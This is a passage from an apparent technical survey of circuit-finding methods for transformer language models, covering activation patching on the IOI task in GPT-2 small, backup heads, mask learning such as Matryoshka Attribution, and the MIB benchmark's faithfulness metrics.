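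The score is positive when the component has more effect with the rest of the model running on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, and negative when it has less. The scores cover all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and were measured on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table ranks the heads from the most positive score to the most negative.

| Head | Class | Denoising score (rank) | Interaction | Noising score (rank) |
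|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | −2.28 | 0.29 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −1.56 | −0.47 (142) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | −0.37 | 0.11 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.24 | 1.21 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.06 | 1.08 (2) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 | 0.45 (7) |

Restoring name mover 9.9 in a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.29, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. When head 9.6 is corrupted, the rest of the model more than makes up for the loss, so exact noising gives a negative score to a head that copies the right name.

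Denoising has the opposite problem with heads early in the circuit. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring only previous-token head 4.11 gives the later heads nothing to detect. The head's whole effect depends on other heads receiving clean information too. A 26-head circuit chosen by denoising score would leave out both previous-token heads, all three duplicate-token heads and three of the four induction heads.

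The size of the interaction depends on the prompts as well as the model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities, which are how far the patch moves the component's output, how far the change of prompt moves everything that bypasses the component, and the largest curvature of the later computation. When they corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping the names, which makes smaller changes, the noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.92. When they used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

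The closer agreement doesn't mean that swapped names give a better account of the circuit, because heads that detect the repeated name barely respond to the swap. All four induction heads also drop out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second by noising with three unrelated names.

Tests on small artificial models can also miss the problem. Researchers sometimes test circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from a program, so the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues examined 129 such models and found essentially no interactions in 99 of them. A method that ignores interactions could therefore do well on these tests and still fail on a trained model.

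A single score for each component also poorly predicts the effect of corrupting a large group. In GPT-2 small, corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, and corrupting the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. Corrupting all 144 lowers it by 3.68, less than corrupting the circuit alone. The heads outside the circuit support the right answer while the circuit is intact, but push towards the wrong name once it is corrupted.

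### Finding backups by removing the primary heads

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head: its noising score and its gradient are both zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, distinguish the two by measuring each head twice. The researcher supplies a set S of primary heads, in this case the three name movers. The method measures the effect of ablating each other head with S in place, then with S removed, and ranks the heads by

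score = (size of the head's effect with S removed) − (size of its effect with S in place)

In an OR gate, B's effect grows from 0 to 1 when A is removed, so B scores 1. An irrelevant head scores 0 because it has no effect either way, but a head that matters equally with and without A also scores 0. The ranking therefore shows only which heads become more important when A is removed.

Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect on the model's whole output instead of on the two names. They compute the variance of the changes in all the tokens' logits, weighting each token by its original probability. The method therefore needs neither a correct answer nor a gradient. It takes two runs per candidate head on each prompt, plus two shared reference runs.

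They used the eight backup heads from Wang and colleagues as the correct answers and measured the area under the ROC curve, which is about 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

| Method | When it measures the heads | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation of one head | Intact model | 0.603 |
| EAP-IG | Intact model | 0.581 |
| AtP* with GradDrop | Intact model | 0.665 |
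| Size of effect | After removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | Both, then the difference | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions, not from exact measurement. When Gong and colleagues computed the same difference from AtP* scores, which are estimates, the area was 0.938.

They also checked whether any similar damage to the model would expose the same heads. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in how far they moved the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an area of only 0.40. The area rose to 0.983 when layer normalization's scaling factors were frozen, so layer normalization doesn't explain the result either.

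The researchers also tested whether the selected heads compensate when the name movers are removed. On Gong and colleagues' prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight documented backups were already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 directly to the logits, and the removal raised their contribution to 1.68. The researchers then removed the name movers again but froze selected heads at their original outputs, which stops those heads from compensating. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, compared with 0.90 for the method's own top eight heads. This suggests that the documented list omits some heads that compensate.

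Some of the other evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues say that knocking out their eight heads along with the name movers closely matches knocking out the documented backups. But the resulting logit differences were 0.99 apart, compared with 1.24 for random heads. The output distributions as a whole matched better. The method's scores agreed with a direct measure of repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

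The apparent conflict between the high area under the curve and the finding that three of the eight backups don't gain importance probably arises partly because Gong and colleagues count any growth in a head's effect on the output, while Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues count only changes in the logit difference. The method also needs a list of primary heads to start from, and a list based on single-head noising is most likely to miss the heads that the model can compensate for losing.

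### Preemption and witnesses

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, in *Slaying the Hydra*, use an approach from the philosophical study of *actual causality*, which asks what caused a particular event. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. Philosophers call this *preemption*, because Suzy's throw prevents Billy's from having its effect.

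The example shows a limit of asking only what would have happened without the suspected cause. One solution is to keep a fact about the actual event fixed, called a *witness*, while changing the suspected cause. Here, the witness is that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If that stays true and Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause.

In a transformer, the witnesses are components downstream of the patched one. The researcher pins them at their values from the original run so that they can't compensate. Suppose head A outputs 1 on the clean prompt, and a later head B outputs 1 only if A outputs 0. Both output 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the logit difference is A + B. Corrupting A normally makes B rise to 1, so the logit difference stays at 1 and A scores 0. With B pinned at its clean value of 0, the logit difference falls to 0 and A scores 1. B's noising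 score is 0 in both cases because B outputs 0 on both prompts.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small:

| Group | Noising score without witnesses | Noising score averaged over witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Primary name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without witnesses, the backups appear about five times as important as the primary name movers they back up, but with witnesses the primary heads score almost twice as much as the backups. The order changes mainly because the primary heads' score rises by about 1.0, as expected if later heads had been hiding their contribution. The backups keep most of their score, which fits Gong and colleagues' finding that these heads already contribute in the intact model. The paper doesn't state how it combined the heads' scores into one number per group, so the order of the two groups is more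 informative than the ratio between them.

### Averaging over sets

Pinning a replacement component at its clean value helps only if that component responds to the patch. In Chen and colleagues' OR gate, A and B work in parallel and B is already active, so the output stays at 1 when A is corrupted, even with B pinned. To see A's importance, a researcher has to corrupt A and B together.

*Slaying the Hydra* combines both ideas in the *witness-integrated set effect* (WISE). Each measurement patches a whole set of components, pins some of the components downstream of it and lets the rest recompute. WISE is the average effect over many choices of patched set and witnesses:

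WISE = average of [LD(clean) − LD(clean, set corrupted, witnesses pinned at clean values)]

The authors also define a denoising version, in which the witnesses stay at their corrupted values.

One way to score a component is to take the average effect of patched sets that include it and subtract the average effect of patched sets of the same size that don't. Suppose we add an irrelevant head, C, to the OR gate formed by A and B. Corrupting A and B together has an effect of 1, while corrupting A and C, or B and C, has none. The sets of two that contain A have an average effect of 0.5, and the one without it has an effect of 0, so A scores 0.5, as does B. C scores −1, because the sets with it have an average effect of 0 and the set without it has an effect of 1.

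Averaging in the results for sets of one, which are all 0, gives 0.25 for A and B and −0.5 for C. Single-head noising gives all three heads the same score, but this method ranks both useful heads above the irrelevant one. C's score is negative because including it leaves less room in the set for A and B, not because C harms the answer. For this reason, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues use the scores only to order the components.

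### How JuntaLearner learns a ranking

Sampling enough sets for every component takes too many runs on a large model. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues therefore developed JuntaLearner, which learns which sets are worth testing. It works as follows:

1. Give every candidate head a number that controls how likely the method is to select it. All the numbers start at zero.
2. Draw several sets of k heads, by adding random noise to every number and taking the k largest.
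3. Optionally choose some components downstream of each set as witnesses.
4. Patch each set on a batch of prompt pairs and measure how far the logit difference falls.
5. Use a gradient to raise the numbers of heads that make the fall larger, then draw new sets.
6. Reduce k in stages and repeat.

Choosing the k largest numbers is an all-or-nothing step, so it has no useful gradient. JuntaLearner therefore uses the actual selection when it runs the model and a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient.

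On GPT-2 small, the set size k falls from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and then 1. A set of 20 heads has a reasonable chance of including both a primary head and its replacement, so their joint effect can appear. But it doesn't show which of the 20 heads caused the effect, and the smaller sets help separate them. A stage can end early if the leading heads have stopped changing. The authors estimate that, on all three models they tested, shrinking the sets gives better circuits than training on single heads throughout.

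For its final ranking, JuntaLearner adds up each head's gradients recorded during training. It first scales each step's gradients to a common size and limits how much any one step can add to a head's total. It doesn't rank heads by the numbers that control the selection, because the optimizer adjusts each number by a similar amount per step whether the head's effect is large or small. Two heads with very different effects can therefore finish with similar numbers. The paper describes the scaling and the limit as engineering choices that don't follow from the definition of WISE.

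The number of runs depends on the length of training, not the number of heads. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, while exact patching of every head took 97 minutes. But on GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, exact patching was two to eight times faster than training.

The witnesses, which changed the order of the IOI groups, contribute little to JuntaLearner's circuits. Its default settings pin no witnesses on any of the three models. The authors fitted a statistical model to all their training runs to estimate each setting's effect. Pinning every eligible witness lowered the predicted faithfulness, necessity and task specificity on GPT-2 small and Llama, though by only about half a standard deviation of the estimate. On Qwen3 it lowered faithfulness and necessity by more, but improved only task specificity. The authors suggest that Qwen3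 may have many backup heads with several functions, but they did not test this.

This may be partly because researchers test a finished circuit without holding anything fixed, so the rest of the model can compensate as usual. A ranking that ignores compensation can then select heads whose removal has little effect.

### Which causal question does each number answer?

In the preemption example, where A is the primary head and B is the later backup, the measurements give different scores because each one captures something different.

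| Measurement | Causal question | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one head | What does the model lose if only this head fails? | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising one head | How much can this head restore alone? | 1 | 0 |
| Noising with later heads pinned | How much does this head contribute when nothing compensates? | 1 | 0 |
| Growth in effect after removing A | Does this head become more important once A fails? | – | 1 |
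| Noising both heads | What does the model lose if both fail? | 1 (joint) | 1 (joint) |

A researcher who wants to delete one head to make the model smaller should use ordinary noising. The backup will take over when A is deleted, so A's score of 0 predicts the result. A researcher who wants to disable the behavior needs the joint effect of removing A and B, because deleting only A leaves the behavior intact. A researcher who wants to explain how the model reached its answer on this prompt needs the pinned score, which credits A and not B.

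The pinned score also has a drawback: it is measured by corrupting a name mover while later heads behave as they did in the intact run, a combination that may not occur on any ordinary prompt. The score can describe how much each head contributed in the intact run without predicting what the model would do if the name mover were removed.

This limits what the comparisons with exact patching in the previous two sections can show. When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, a method that matched exact patching perfectly would rank name mover 9.6 at 142nd out of 144 heads. Zhang and Wang, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, instead swapped the names in the IOI prompts, which makes interactions smaller but also hides the heads that detect the repeated name.

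## Can the ranking of components be learned directly?

Most of the scores described so far come from a fixed formula or a planned set of patches, and the researcher finds out only afterwards whether the top-ranked components make a working circuit. JuntaLearner learns its ranking by patching small sets of heads and looking for those that damage performance most. *Mask learning* instead trains directly for a working circuit, by patching most of the model and searching for the few components that are enough for it to still perform the task.

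### Training a mask

Each component gets a trainable weight α between 0 and 1. When the model runs on the clean prompt, the component's output becomes

output = α × (its own computation) + (1 − α) × (its corrupted value)

A weight of α = 1 keeps the component's original output, α = 0 replaces it with the patched output, and values in between mix the two. The model's parameters stay frozen. Because the model's answer changes smoothly with every α, one backward pass gives the gradient for all of them, and gradient descent can adjust them together.

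Optimizing task performance alone does little to push most weights to zero, so older methods add a penalty for keeping too many components. The number of components kept changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so some methods penalize the sum of the weights instead. Others make each weight random and penalize the expected number above zero.

Edge Pruning (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) makes the weights random and trains one for every edge. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. To get an edge's weight at each step, the method adds noise to the edge's trainable score and squashes the result into a number s between 0 and 1. It then computes 1.2s − 0.1 and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. An s of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to 0, while 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1. Training can therefore remove or keep an edge completely,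 while edges with weights between 0 and 1 still have a gradient.

The researcher also sets a target t for the share of edges to remove. A target of 0.99 leaves about 325 of GPT-2 small's edges. If r is the share removed so far, the penalty is

λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)²

Training raises both multipliers, λ₁ and λ₂, while too few edges have gone.

The researcher has to tune the learning rate, the sparsity target and the schedule for phasing in the penalty, and training can still be unstable. Each run also produces a circuit of roughly one size, so comparing circuits of 100, 300 and 1,000 edges requires training three masks.

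### What to put in a removed component's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, improved the value that replaces a removed component. A replacement can hurt the model by removing information about the prompt, which they call *deletion*, or by inserting false information, which they call *spoofing*. For example, in the formula for the S-inhibition heads in IOI, LD ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T, flipping the position signal P from 1 to −1 lowers the logit difference by 4.62. If the formula also holds when there is no signal (P = 0), deleting the signal would lower it by only 2.31. The other half of the damage would then come from pointing the model to the wrong name.

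*Optimal ablation* replaces a component's output with one constant for all prompts. The constant starts at the component's average output, and gradient descent adjusts it to bring the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the deletion is complete, and the fitting keeps spoofing low. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage, because the average loss over many random values can't be lower than the loss at the best single value.

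On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component did 33% as much damage as mean ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Its ranking of the components correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from paired prompts, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation. Optimal ablation therefore gives a ranking similar to that from paired prompts without a matched corrupted prompt, which is hard to write for some tasks.

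Li and Janson combined optimal ablation with their mask-learning algorithm, *uniform gradient sampling*. Averaging the gradient of a component's weight over values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 gives the exact effect of switching that component from patched to kept, for the same reason that integrated gradients works. Like Edge Pruning, the algorithm trades performance against the number of edges and needs a new run for each circuit size.

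### One run for every circuit size

Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), named after nested Russian dolls, replaces the sparsity penalty with a budget that changes at every step. It works as follows:

1. Give each of the N components a score of zero.
2. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1, and draw a prompt pair.
3. Turn the scores into mask weights that add up to k.
4. Run the clean prompt with every component mixed according to its weight.
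5. Use the gradient of the logit difference to update the scores, and return to step 2.

For step 3, the method adds the same number c to every score and applies the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so each weight is σ(score + c). It searches for the c that makes the weights add up to k. Here are the results for three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2:

| Component | Score | Weight with k = 1 (c = −1.11) | Weight with k = 2 (c = 1.11) |
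|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| C | −2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

With a budget of 1, A's output is 71% its own computation and 29% its corrupted value, while C's is almost entirely corrupted.

With plain gradient descent, step 5 changes each score by

learning rate × α(1 − α) × (the component's effect − the average effect)

The effect comes from the attribution patching formula, applied to the masked run instead of the clean one. The average weights each component by its α(1 − α). Suppose k = 1 and the effects of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0. Their values of α(1 − α) are 0.21, 0.19 and 0.04, so the average effect is 1.34. With a learning rate of 1, A's score falls by 0.07, B's rises by 0.12 and C's falls by 0.05. B's score rises because keeping more of B would help more than keeping more of A. Since α(1 − α) is largest at α = 0.5, training concentrates on components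 near the cutoff.

A larger budget raises c, which raises every weight but never changes the order. After training, the researcher ranks the components by score and keeps the top k in full. The top 10 are always among the top 20, so a single run gives nested circuits of every size.

Nesting can rule out some of the best circuits. Suppose that component X alone restores half the behavior, while Y and Z together restore all of it but neither restores any alone. The best circuit of one component is X and the best circuit of two is Y and Z, but no single ranking gives both. Such conflicts seem uncommon. When Arora and colleagues trained two older kinds of mask at several sizes without requiring nesting, the larger masks still contained, on average, 90% of the smaller masks' components for one kind and 97% for the other.

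### Why the first step matches integrated gradients

At the start all the scores are zero, so every component gets the same weight, t = k/N. The masked run is then a point on the path from the corrupted run (t = 0) to the clean one (t = 1), and drawing k at random picks a random point on it. The expected update is therefore an average of gradients along the path, as in integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are

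(learning rate / 6) × (integrated gradients − their average over all components)

with a small error that shrinks as the number of components grows. The version of integrated gradients here weights each point by 6t(1 − t), so the midpoint counts 1.5 times and a point a tenth of the way along counts 0.54 times. Subtracting the average doesn't affect the ranking.

This first step helps with redundancy. Suppose two heads each output 1, a later component caps their sum at 1, and a third head is irrelevant. On the clean run the sum is above the cap, so attribution patching gives all three heads a score of zero. With k = 1, each head gets a weight of 1/3, and the sum is 2/3, below the cap. Each useful head then has an effect of 1 and gains 0.07, while the irrelevant head loses 0.15. With k = 2, the sum is 4/3, above the cap, so nothing changes.

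From the second step on, the scores differ, so training increasingly tests each component alongside the ones that already rank high. A version of MAttr without learning produced circuits about as good as those from integrated gradients, and the full method did better on all 12 combinations of model and task. Integrated gradients ranks name mover 9.6 in the IOI circuit near the bottom, as exact noising did, but MAttr and the older mask methods give it a high score. One likely reason is that at small budgets the mask also patches most of the heads that would compensate for its loss.

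### How much compute it takes

For whole components, MAttr trains for 500 steps, with one backward pass per step. Exact patching took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes on the same tasks. MAttr needs 5,000 training steps for edges.

Arora and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of circuit sizes takes about 50 times as much compute with older masks as with MAttr. For most tasks, they trained eight or nine older masks, one for each size, at 3,000 steps each. Eight masks take 24,000 steps, which is 48 times MAttr's 500. The separate runs account for a factor of about eight, and the longer runs for a factor of six. The gap would be smaller if the older masks could be trained in fewer steps. Even with the extra compute, the older masks scored lower than MAttr on the benchmark.

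MAttr also needs less tuning. For whole components, only the learning rate mattered, and a wide range of values worked. Scoring single neurons also required raising ε, a constant in the Adam optimizer, from its default of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻². With the default, Adam's first update depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient rather than its size, which discards the information about which neurons matter most.

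### The disagreement over MLP blocks

Arora and colleagues compared MAttr's ranking of components with those of other methods. The rankings were largely similar for attention heads, but for MLP blocks, the gradient methods that performed poorly on the benchmark gave rankings clearly different from MAttr's. Exact patching, the older masks and the better gradient methods gave closer rankings. On IOI in GPT-2 small, plain attribution patching was the outlier. This fits the poor scores that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues got from attribution patching for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large.

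Published claims about whether an MLP block matters, or how much of a circuit consists of MLP blocks, are therefore weak evidence if they rest on a single gradient per prompt. Averaging gradients helps, but only with enough points. For IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B, component rankings from integrated gradients with five points did no better on the benchmark than a random order, while rankings with ten points did far better. The five points that Hanna and colleagues chose for edges in GPT-2 small may therefore be too few for other models or for whole components.

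This matters for the findings that EAP-IG circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, or that EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks above attention heads. These findings take little compute to check, because patching every MLP block exactly takes only 12 runs per prompt in GPT-2 small and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. Published rankings of heads depend less on the choice of method, although several methods can share the same error, as they do for head 9.6.

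### A policy that prunes edges

MAttr still starts from nothing on every new task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train one network, called a *policy*, to prune edges for many tasks in GPT-2 small. The policy's input describes each edge, including its EAP-IG score, the layers it connects and whether it is still present. At each step the policy removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes every edge leaving one component, or stops. A run of the model then measures how closely the remaining circuit matches the full model's predictions. The reward for each step is the change in

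w × (share of edges removed) − λ × (shortfall in faithfulness below a target)

Since λ is large, removing edges pays only while the circuit stays faithful.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviors, but these were four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, so they involved only three mechanisms. The search also began from the 3,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, so the policy could not recover any edge that EAP-IG had ranked lower.

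Within those limits, what the policy learned carried over to seven new tasks. After brief extra training on each, it found circuits of 290 to 700 edges with a faithfulness between 0.89 and 0.995. Policies trained from scratch on the same tasks for more than twice as long kept 1.3 to 3.3 times as many edges. The policy also corrected some of EAP-IG's errors. EAP-IG ranked between 30% and 50% of the edges the policy kept too low to include them in a circuit of the same size, yet deleting those edges lowered faithfulness on nine of the ten tasks tested.

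The policy is worse than older methods at finding a single circuit. On nine of the ten tasks, ACDC found a smaller circuit that reached the target. For completing acronyms, ACDC needed 103 edges, while the policy needed 445. Khadka lists about 2,500 forward passes per task for the policy, fewer than ACDC takes, but this excludes roughly 40,000 for the extra training on each new task and 600,000 for the original training.

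### Does the model use what the mask finds?

Training a mask finds a small subnetwork that can perform the task when everything else is patched, but a large model may contain many such subnetworks and normally rely on a different one. The mask can't create new computation, but it can change the effect of existing computation by removing whatever opposes it. The risk of finding a subnetwork the model doesn't normally rely on grows with the number of mask weights to train. There are 157 for the components of GPT-2 small, including the input, and hundreds of thousands for the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

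The evidence from neurons supports this objection. Feucht and colleagues used causal interventions to identify neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that help compute the answers to addition and calendar problems. When Arora and colleagues checked how highly each method ranked these neurons, the older mask methods did no better than chance. Yet the circuits those methods found had a larger logit difference, averaged over all circuit sizes, than those found by integrated gradients. A circuit can therefore perform well without containing the neurons that the model is known to use. MAttr ranked the known neurons at least as high as integrated gradients did, but only with plain gradient descent or the larger ε. With Adam's default setting, it also did no better than chance.

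MAttr's circuits can also exaggerate the model's behavior. A circuit that matches the model has a faithfulness of 1, but the edge circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small averaged 10.6 across sizes. Training to maximize the logit difference favors leaving out components that reduce it, such as the negative name movers. This training goal causes the excess more than mask learning itself does. On ten tests with whole components, faithfulness averaged 1.67 after training with the logit difference and 0.98 after training with KL divergence. The small circuits ranked the right answer above the wrong one about equally often either way, so KL divergence is the better choice for a researcher who wants to reproduce the model's behavior.

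One way to answer the objection is to remove the circuit and see whether the behavior stops. Khadka did this on the seven new tasks, and faithfulness fell to about zero, as low as when every edge is cut. But these circuits had 480 to 1,175 edges, and as with the animacy circuits, part of the drop may come from cutting the token embeddings off from the first MLP block. Khadka also found that the circuits contained most of the components named in earlier work, for example 11 of the 12 for subject–verb agreement. But a circuit with hundreds of edges could include many of the model's 156 components by chance, so this overlap means little without the same count for random circuits.

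Arora and colleagues found that MAttr rankings learned on one arithmetic task also worked on related ones. This is some evidence that the rankings are not accidents of training, because a subnetwork that happens to fit a single dataset is less likely to transfer. They also trained MAttr in reverse, patching the top k components and rewarding the corrupted prompt's answer. Each ranking did best on the test it was trained for, so the components that keep the task working are not quite the same as those that change the answer when patched. A component that ranks high in both directions is more likely to be one the model uses.

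## How is a discovered circuit judged, and which methods do best?

Accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a working circuit, so researchers also test the finished circuit. They usually measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they patch everything outside the circuit.

### Why faithfulness can exceed 1

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define faithfulness as

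faithfulness = [LD(circuit) − LD(everything patched)] / [LD(full model) − LD(everything patched)]

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. With every component patched, it behaves as if it had read the corrupted prompt, which favors the other name, so the logit difference is −1. If the circuit has a logit difference of 6.5, its faithfulness is

(6.5 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 7.5 / 5 = 1.5

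A value of 0 means the circuit does no better than a fully patched model, and 1 means it matches the full model. At 1.5, the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This *overshoot* happens when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. In IOI, a negative name mover lowers the score of "Mary", so leaving it out raises the logit difference. The effect can be even larger if the corrupted prompt swaps the names, because the patched head then lowers the score of "John" instead.

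Faithfulness also depends on how researchers average over prompts. Arora and colleagues compute a ratio for each prompt pair and average the ratios, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues, in *Slaying the Hydra*, average the logit differences first and then divide. Suppose the gap between the full and the fully patched model is 5 on one pair and 0.1 on another, and the circuit recovers 4 and 0.5 respectively. The ratios are 0.8 and 5, which average 2.9. Averaging first gives 4.5 / 5.1 ≈ 0.88. A few prompts on which the model barely distinguishes the answers can therefore dominate the average of ratios.

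### Why overlap with a known circuit is a poor test

Syed and colleagues judged EAP by how many edges of hand-found circuits it recovered. Hanna and colleagues argued in 2024 for testing faithfulness instead. Overlap counts every edge equally, but some edges matter far more than others. On subject–verb agreement, a circuit with 99 of the 100 correct edges hardly works if the missing edge is the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP block.

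A circuit can also work well despite overlapping little with the hand-found one, for example by using different heads from a redundant group. The hand-found circuit may be incomplete, as it is for IOI, and most tasks have no hand-found circuit.

### The MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) because researchers had been testing new methods on their own choice of tasks and metrics. One of its two tracks compares circuit-finding methods on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on much larger models.

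| Task | What the model has to do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Complete the sentence with the indirect object | All four |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Pick the letter of an object's color, which the question states | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC Easy | Answer grade-school science questions | Gemma, Llama |
| ARC Challenge | Answer harder questions of the same kind | Llama |

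The benchmark excludes models from tasks they can't do. GPT-2 small, for example, gets 92% on IOI but only 6% on the color questions. The benchmark also excludes Gemma and Qwen from the arithmetic task because they split numbers into single digits. Researchers had already studied IOI and arithmetic extensively, and Mueller and colleagues added the multiple-choice tasks because those had been studied less. Including both kinds helps show whether a method works only on the tasks researchers used to develop it.

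Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner, so all methods have to account for the same contrast. Researchers find circuits on the training data and can test them on a public test set. Leaderboard scores come from a private test set, whose IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training or test data.

MIB measures circuit size in edges, even for circuits made of whole components or single neurons. A component counts as all its outgoing edges, and part of a component counts as that fraction of them. If a circuit includes a quarter of the output dimensions of an MLP block with 100 outgoing edges, that adds 25 edges to the circuit's size. This puts whole-component circuits at a disadvantage, because including a component for one useful edge means counting all its outgoing edges.

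The benchmark also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to do IOI through a known circuit, so they could measure overlap with the correct circuit, using the area under the ROC curve. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG scored 0.71, and random rankings scored 0.44. The version of EAP-IG that mixes the activations of one layer at a time did best, at 0.81. Surprisingly, exact edge patching scored only 0.28, which means it tended to rank the circuit's edges below the others.

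Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done poorly because its long runtime forced them to use fewer examples. They add that the effects of patching edges separately may not predict the effect of patching many together. Too few examples would normally push the score towards 0.5, not far below it, so the small sample is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### CPR and CMD

A single circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, so MIB tests ten sizes for each method: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. It then summarizes the resulting curve in two ways:

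- The *integrated circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
- The *integrated circuit–model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 means a perfect match.

If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k running from 0 to 1

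Mueller and colleagues separate two goals that researchers had been calling "faithfulness": finding the components that make the model succeed, and reproducing everything the model does, including its failures. CPR suits the first goal and CMD the second.

Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. MIB estimates them with the trapezoidal rule, which gives the circuit containing 50% of the model a weight of 0.40 and the four circuits of 1% or less a combined weight of 0.014. A method could therefore lose almost no CPR even if its circuits of 1% or less were useless. The full model always has a faithfulness of 1 and a weight of 0.25, so even a useless ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25.

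A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a much higher CPR requires overshoot. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), Li and Janson's mask-learning method, trains circuits to match the model's predictions. On IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD was 0.03, close to a perfect match, but its CPR was 0.97, lower than plain EAP's 1.20.

### Results on the public test set

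Edin and colleagues compared GIM, which changes the backward pass to account for interactions, with the benchmark's earlier methods. The table shows averages over eleven combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction as one task. The CMD for random rankings is the mean of Mueller and colleagues' values.

| Method | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.72 |
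| Information flow routes | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

The information flow routes method does little better than random here. It uses no patching and selects an edge if the output of one component is similar to the input of the next.

GIM has more than twice EAP's CPR but almost the same CMD. No single set of circuits could have both of GIM's scores, because a CPR of 2.13 means that faithfulness averages 2.13, and its average distance from 1, which CMD measures, would then be at least 1.13. The two scores come from different circuits because the researchers rank edges by signed score for CPR and by magnitude for CMD. GIM's CMD therefore doesn't measure how closely its high-CPR circuits match the model.

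Some of GIM's largest leads are on the color questions, where its CPR for Qwen was 2.47, compared with 1.16 for EAP-IG. The public test set has only 50 of these questions, so this gap is less certain than a gap on IOI, which has 1,000 test prompts.

### Ensembles and the leaderboard

The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, in which Nikankin and colleagues tested their filter for unstable edges, used MIB to compare entries. Mondorf and colleagues entered ensembles, which combine the results of several methods. Edin and colleagues list one of them, Hybrid-ens, which joins EAP-IG with a mask-learning method similar to UGS. They give its CPR for three combinations:

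| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Color questions, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGS | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid-ens | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

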